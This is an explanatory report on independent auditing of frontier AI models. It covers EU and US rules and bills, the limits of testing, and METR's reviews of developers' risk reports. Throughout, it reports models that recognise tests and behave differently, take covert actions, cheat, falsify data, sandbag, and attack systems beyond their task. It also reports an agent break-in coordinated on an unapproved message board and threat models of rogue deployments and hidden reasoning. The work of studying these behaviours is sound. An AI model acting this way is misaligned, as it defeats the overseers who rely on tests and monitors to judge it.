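In the European Union, the duty to use external evaluators comes from a code of practice rather than from the AI Act. The Act requires companies to evaluate their models but lets them do so internally. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, says that companies should also have qualified independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk. A company can skip the external test if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed. It can also skip the test if it searched early enough for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After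 release, companies should give some external evaluators free access for research.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This puts some pressure on non-signatories to use outside evaluators but does not quite require them to. The second exception deals with the shortage of assessors that the industry complains about, but a company that wants to avoid a test may be tempted to make only a half-hearted search for an assessor.

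### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for compulsory checks is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

| Developer | Threshold | Duties, in addition to those in the rows above |
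|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or began training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual independent audit of compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment of whether its measures against catastrophic risk are adequate |

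The revenue and spending are measured over the previous three years and include those of affiliates. Developers that break these rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost up to $365 million.

The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while the verifier who does the ongoing assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill defines good enough as making the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to the break-even rule for acting on a safety claim, but it counts society's gains and losses instead of the developer's. It has the same weakness, because a verifier could approve almost any model by assuming enormous benefits.

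Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then order the developer to stop training, releasing or internally using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order in court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

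A verifier might instead find a serious weakness that is not yet an imminent danger. Fathom (2026), which otherwise praised the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early. This would be valuable because weaknesses are easiest to fix before anyone is about to exploit them.

A developer's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its models are. Under the bill, a developer that has spent $9 billion on AI would need only the annual compliance audit, even if its model was as capable as a larger rival's. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the thresholds let smaller innovators build technology without unnecessary red tape. The bill would let the government raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

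#### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought the pieces of his wider AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December.

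The main dispute has been about state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. On 19 November, Trahan released a new outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. The full text had not been published by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

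The industry wants a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which don't concern audits of the most capable models. A single standard would reduce duplicated work, but a weak one could protect the public less than Illinois's law alone would.

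Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a discussion on 1 December among a Utah legislator, the head of an industry trade group and a privacy advocate. The legislator and the advocate doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year, while the head of the trade group expected some movement, though its scope was uncertain.

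#### Other federal proposals

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test powerful models before release, with participation compulsory, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would override state AI laws.
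- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

A law's definitions can easily leave out the case that prompted it, as the Kill Switch Act shows. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers also cover internal use.

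### What government testers can compel

A government can also do the checking itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from leading developers, but it relies on agreements with them because it has no legal power to demand a model or a company's records, or to delay a release. Its bargaining power comes from its expertise, its access to classified knowledge about weapons, and developers' wish for good relations with the government. A company that expects a bad result can decline, offer less access, or provide the model too late for the findings to matter.

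The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models for testing before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before a planned release. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes the arrangement as voluntary.

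CAISI cannot order a company to submit to a test, but the US government has stronger powers elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), that same month it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before they became available again. A company that knows the government can stop its sales has a good reason to cooperate with testing.

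This pressure may produce real checks, but the public cannot judge them because the White House has kept its framework for evaluating models secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Companies also have reason to dislike a system that can halt their sales without a published standard. The FRONTIER Act would be the only basis on which federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to give written reasons for its order, justify it at a hearing and lift it once the risk had passed. A legal duty can therefore protect developers from arbitrary decisions, as well as protecting the public.

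The EU's powers go further than those of the British and American testing bodies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and fine a company that refuses. It may evaluate a model when the company's own information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, so the power is a backup and does not guarantee every model an official test.

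### Whether a legal duty becomes box-ticking

Opponents of compulsory audits warn that companies and auditors will fill in forms without making anything safer. Compliance audits are especially prone to this because they test a company against its own framework, even if that framework demands little. The FRONTIER Act would limit the problem by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, though these would need to be strict enough to improve safety.

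Some routine checks are still worth requiring. A compulsory monthly check that Anthropic's filters covered everything they were supposed to would have been dull, but it might have revealed the eleven-month gap within weeks.

Fathom wants checkers to go beyond the paperwork and examine the models with their own tools, as crash testers do with cars. It also supports a legal standard that requires adequate protection against catastrophe without prescribing the methods. Checkers could then improve their tests as models change, and a company could not prepare for one fixed test. According to Fathom, checkers would stay honest because the government could revoke the licence of any whose work "does not hold up in the field".

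That threat works well when failures are common. If a verifier approves products that customers soon find faulty, the regulator has evidence against it. But a verifier that approves models with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe will probably look competent for years. Regulators would need another way to find bad verifiers. They could give each verifier a model with a planted weakness, or a set of records with an important entry missing, and see which ones notice. If repeated often enough, these tests would also give a first estimate of the share of false claims that a verifier catches, at least for the kinds of fault that regulators think to plant.

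Matt Schruers, who heads the computer industry's trade group, argues that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standard, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Keith also reports that Utah legislators are still working out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Both problems need answers before a regulator can fairly punish a company for failing an audit, but they are weaker reasons to delay simpler duties. A law could already require a large developer to let a qualified outsider test its model and safeguards and publish what they examined and what the company refused to show. The results would help to write the standard that Schruers asks for, and legislators could add a pass mark once different checkers reached similar verdicts on the same evidence.

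## The case that no present check can show a frontier model to be safe

Some researchers think today's methods are too weak to show that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is safe. On this view, using an independent evaluator removes a conflict of interest but doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the methods are too weak. A law requiring developers to give evaluators access would not improve those methods.

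Barnett and Thiergart set out this view early, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They accept that tests can prove a model has an ability, and that very thorough tests could in principle show whether people can misuse it. But they argue that tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability, reliably forecast what later models will do, or establish how a model would behave when acting on its own. They think more testing of the same kind would not help as long as evaluators judge models only by the behaviour they observe.

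Evaluators were still worried two years later. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, though he counts them among the industry's best evidence. Both views can be right, because the best available evidence can still be too weak for the decision that depends on it.

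### Abilities that testers fail to find

Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator who had stopped at 5% would have badly underestimated the model and could not have detected the mistake from that score.

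This problem may be solvable for misuse, because evaluators only need to find more of what a model can do than attackers could. They may have a version without safety training, or permission to train the model for the dangerous task. If they still can't get it to do the task, ordinary criminals using the public product probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. Evaluators also lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights, and they may be less skilled than a hostile state's experts.

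This solution does not work for a model that pursues its own aims, because the model might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit. It might also deliberately underperform in tests. Further training can sometimes reveal a model's abilities, but only if the trainers have examples of the skill, and they would have none for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

Developers also test for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones, so they have time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee that abilities will arrive in that order. If the weaker ability and the dangerous one first appear in the same model, the developer gets no advance warning. A test before release may also come too late, since a misaligned model could do harm during training or while the company's own staff use it.

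### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently then, which is why researchers measure evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *r* when it thinks it is in real use, recognises a share *q* of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see a failure rate of only (1 − *q*)*r*. If they run *n* tests and see no failures, the 95% upper bound on *r* is about:

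3 / (*n*(1 − *q*))

This is the usual 3/*n* bound with fewer useful tests. The evaluator needs twice as many tests if the model recognises half of them and a hundred times as many if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, no number is enough. The evaluator also has to know *q*, which is difficult because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Apollo Research and OpenAI encountered this problem in a joint 2025 study. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, then tested it on 26 evaluations that differed from its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and further experiments showed that this recognition itself made covert actions less common. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted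 for part of the improvement.

Measurements from 2026 show that models can usually recognise tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The paper treats these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided that it answers honestly. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

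Models also raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which had three days to test a near-final version of the model for deception and sabotage. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning also referred to being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of evaluation awareness.

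#### What awareness does to behaviour

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the internal computations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice in 43% of the audit records, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how much to discount the audit.

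Outside Anthropic, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) took a task in which Claude models tend to cheat and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

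*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern in six OpenAI models, which all did worse in a safety test than in similar real work. The test measured whether an agent respects a barrier, such as a message denying it access, or looks for a way around it. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

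The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. They respected the barrier 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at a purpose, so the two experiments may agree more than they first appear to.

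When a model is aware that it is being tested, the effect on its score depends on the model and on what it thinks the evaluator wants. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming it makes every model look safer by the same amount, and they can't take a good score or a bad one at face value.

Evaluators detect awareness mostly by reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model does not always put its awareness into words. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI based this largely on tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and said Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. Even so, a future fall in the measured rate of awareness would be hard to interpret, because the model might only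 have stopped writing about it.

### Use that differs from the test

Developers can make a test realistic by building it from real work. To test Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given earlier models, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step with simulated tools. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, a far smaller share than in Apollo's evaluation. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

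This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about how often Astra misbehaves elsewhere, because customers use it for different tasks, and OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about internal use. The simulation was also imperfect. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

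Realistic tests also go out of date. According to Infobae, OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that more powerful models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses and artificial obstacles, so a test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An evaluator who reruns last year's test unchanged on this year's model may therefore be measuring something different.

Some dangers also go untested because nobody thought of them. Models learn from far more varied material than any person does, so Barnett and Thiergart expect them to develop abilities that evaluators considered implausible. Recruiting evaluators from different backgrounds reduces this problem, but nobody can measure how much of it remains.

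### Many agents at once

A company may run thousands of copies of a model as agents, and a test of one copy can miss what happens when they interact. Suppose an agent starts something harmful in one task out of 1,000. It would pass a test of 100 tasks about 90% of the time. But if 1,000 agents each do one task, the chance that at least one of them starts something harmful is about 63%. If other agents can read that agent's messages and copy it, the harmful behaviour can become common in the group.

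After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began testing how agents respond to one another. In one test reported in the system card, an agent doing an ordinary browsing task could reach a message board that contained instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% and never followed the instructions.

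Those results are encouraging for Astra, but the test involved one agent and a board of prewritten messages rather than a group whose members could influence one another. OpenAI adds that none of its measurements covers communication between agents working for the same user in its Codex tool, although it had noticed such communication in internal tests. Evaluators could test larger groups, but the possible combinations of tasks, tools and messages multiply much faster than evaluators' budgets grow.

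### Proof in place of testing

A mathematical proof could cover every case at once, which no set of tests can do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of dangerous systems to provide something closer to an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. With better engineering theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. By contrast, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

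Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what its builders are unsure about.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

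Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant. The world model would describe how pressure responds to each valve, and the specification might allow dangerous pressure with a probability of at most one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the system stays within this limit for every sensor reading the world model allows. The proof would hold even if the system could recognise a test, because it would not rely on a sample of the system's behaviour. Outsiders could also check the proof without trusting the developer, and concentrate on whether the world model and the specification were right.

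The doubts are about the world model and the specification. If the verifier proves that the chance of harm is below one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out a way for harm to happen, the true chance could be nearly 1%. Engineers can describe a valve well, but the world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover how millions of people might act on the assistant's answers and how other software would respond. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification, and they acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or having a system learn them, but a learned definition of harm also needs checking.

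Developers could have an AI system learn the world model from data. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not make such a model safe to rely on, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. A model that is right about almost everything can still be wrong about the rare event that matters, and testing for that error raises all the earlier difficulties.

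*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) makes a more hopeful case. It cites research in which the errors of learned world models could be measured, and in which agents could improve their behaviour with guarantees of safety. That work may fairly soon lead to useful proofs about limited systems, but a proof about a frontier model in open use is much further off, too late to help anyone deciding whether to release one today.

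### When a passed check creates false confidence

If a check cannot establish safety, a pass may do harm because people may believe that it has. In the earlier example, a pass lowered the chance that the claim was false from 5% to about 1.1%. Suppose that before the check, people used the system only where a false claim would do 10 units of harm, and that afterwards they trust it with work where a false claim would do 100. The expected harm rises from 0.5 to about 1.1 units, even though the check was honest and informative. Unless the benefits grow enough to offset this increase, people would have been better off without the check.

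A check that catches no false claims is worse, because the chance that the claim is false stays at about 5% while people behave as if it had fallen. This could happen if a model recognises every test. An independent check may then do more harm than the developer's own, since customers are more likely to believe an outsider than a developer praising its own product.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how qualifications to safety claims get lost. On the launch page, OpenAI told customers that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", citing a test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. In a different test, a simulation run by UK AISI, the system card reports that Astra attacked systems outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.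 The launch page did not mention these results. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of the limits of its tests, explaining that an absence of failures in them does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

UK AISI's result is also limited because Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and UK AISI does not know how much this affected the model's actions. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly judged to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

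### What a limited conclusion is good for

Auditors can reply that they examine specific claims about specific versions of a model on a given date, and report what they could not assess, without claiming to prove the model safe. Mowshowitz describes an agreement of this kind between Apollo and OpenAI. Over four months, six people will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, including any questions it could not answer.

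Alex Mallen told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems that game their tasks are not doing so for a very long-term goal. That evidence applies only to current systems, but it gives people reason to consider one of the most alarming explanations for their cheating less likely.

A limited conclusion is enough when the decision doesn't depend on anything outside it. A company replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra for coding needs to know which of the two misbehaves less in that work, and OpenAI's simulation is evidence that Astra does. A limited conclusion is also enough when the auditor finds a failure, because a developer can fix a fault without knowing how many others remain. It is also enough for a small release that staff monitor closely and can reverse.

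An audit report that admits what the auditor could not assess is not enough when the decision depends on that missing information. Before giving a model unattended control of something where one failure would be irreversible, people need to know how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. A report that leaves this question open gives them no grounds for going ahead. The report's conclusion may also become outdated too soon, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

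Barnett and Thiergart proposed a stricter rule in an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024). Developers would have to state and justify every assumption behind their evaluations, and stop development if they could not justify them adequately. After Apollo's verdict on Astra, it would be hard to justify assuming that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. The rule might therefore stop work on most frontier models. Its supporters may think that right, but most developers would not accept it. A less drastic version would restrict each model to uses for which its developer can justify the assumptions. For example, if the auditor cannot tell how a model behaves unattended, the developer would not run it unattended.

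## Whether outside checks find what developers miss

A check that cannot prove a model safe is still useful if it catches mistakes the developer would otherwise act on. Little has been published about such checks on frontier AI, and METR wrote much of it. In an older case from medicine, outsiders could measure directly how far a developer's figures were off.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, built a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

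*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The team did not need to know how the model worked, because they had its scores and could see who developed sepsis.

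A common measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the model scored only 0.63 at Michigan. It therefore ranked about 37 of every 100 such pairs wrongly, while a hospital relying on Epic's figures would have expected 17 to 24. The researchers described their study as the first independent validation of the tool.

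In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis of its sepsis model wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, a definition he considered imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a later study of several health systems found the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A developer can therefore honestly report a figure that is wrong for the people who rely on it, and rerunning its analysis on its own data would not reveal the problem.

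The Michigan team could compare the model's predictions with what happened, because more than 2,500 of the hospital stays involved sepsis. Evaluators of frontier AI have no record of AI catastrophes to compare with developers' forecasts, so they mostly have to examine the reasoning behind those forecasts.

### METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

METR published four such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026.

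| What METR reviewed | Time | What METR saw | Verdict on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of whether attackers could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous (October 2025) | Short; OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days | A draft paper, a description of the training data, transcripts from tests of another model | None; METR reviewed the method only |
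| Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low (October 2025) | About ten weeks | The unredacted report, an internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Agreed |
| The same claim for Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | About three weeks | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed |
| Anthropic's claim that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low (May 2026) | About seven weeks | A private supplement, including the questions in a staff survey | Agreed, because of evidence from elsewhere |

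#### OpenAI's retraining tests

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone retrain it. The company therefore tried to train a dangerous version itself, to see whether the model could reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. OpenAI listed the adopted and rejected recommendations in the document it published with the model.

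An earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, so the fourth, on which experts were still ahead, mattered a lot. METR asked for further checks on it, and OpenAI corrected faults in the test and reran every model. The faults had inflated the models' scores and made the models look more dangerous than they were. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test and measured how often the model had refused a task rather than failed it.

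METR had less success when it asked which results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not share them, so the outsiders who had improved the tests did not learn what score would have stopped the release.

#### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

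One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave out bad intentions, which would mislead anyone who relies on that reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

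METR's main disagreement was about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that misaligned reasoning might be simple, almost instinctive, and need no words. Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because a model that seemed unreliable would get less work and fewer chances to do harm. METR doubted this and thought a misaligned model might prefer to mislead researchers about its abilities and wait for a better opportunity.

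These objections slightly lowered METR's confidence but did not change its verdict, because Opus 4 was not capable enough for them to matter much. During the review, the number of issues METR raised fell from 23 to 12, and some of the 12 were new. METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and said the company's proposed steps for future models were promising.

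Five months later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) made two major objections to the case for Opus 4.6. One was that Anthropic's tests of the model's aims relied on artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in detail whether the model recognised them as artificial and behaved differently. The reviewers also knew of misconduct that these tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though the testing setup and the methods for detecting cheating were not identical.

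The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR at least mostly agreed with three of Anthropic's four central claims, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft of the review. METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones, but the two major objections remained. METR also kept an objection that it could make only because it had read the previous year's report. Anthropic's 2025 argument explicitly depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report did not list that assumption.

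Developers can take a long time to adopt a recommendation. In October 2025, METR suggested that Anthropic test how well its models can tell evaluations from real use, and in March 2026 it asked the company to study how that ability affected the results. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was measuring how often a model's awareness of being tested influenced its choices. METR's advice may have contributed to that work, but other researchers were asking for the same thing.

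#### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months of improvements to its tools. Of the 16 people who answered, three at first thought the model probably could with those improvements, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

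In its March review, METR warned that contacting the people who had given alarming answers might pressure them into changing those answers, but it accepted that all five had changed their minds. Anthropic supplied more detail for the next review, and METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company had counted a missing answer as a reassuring one, and METR's first review had repeated the mistake. METR expected Anthropic to correct it in the public report.

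A bigger weakness was that the survey's most reassuring answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. Even if all 16 people had chosen it from the start, each might have meant 1% or 49%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, asking more people and wording the questions more neutrally.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the published evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

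METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it. This objection became important within months. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast while people still directed the work. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times, so METR had not found something the company missed. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the finding surprised METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. The investigation gave the public an estimate from outside Anthropic and gave METR a reason to change its mind.

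### Four companies at once

When METR reviews a single report, the developer decides what the argument is about. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR chose the question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

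Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts it could publish, and then wrote the public report. It sorted the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

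METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months. In July, OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face on an unapproved message board. The test they were running in was authorised, so the incident may not meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, but it is closer to what METR had warned about than to a reassuring account of agents under control.

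An outside evaluator can check whether a weakness is common to the industry. A single developer can describe its own agents, but it cannot see its rivals' internal models. METR reduced this benefit by avoiding obvious comparisons between companies, so readers learned about a risk that four companies might share but not which of them had the most work to do.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

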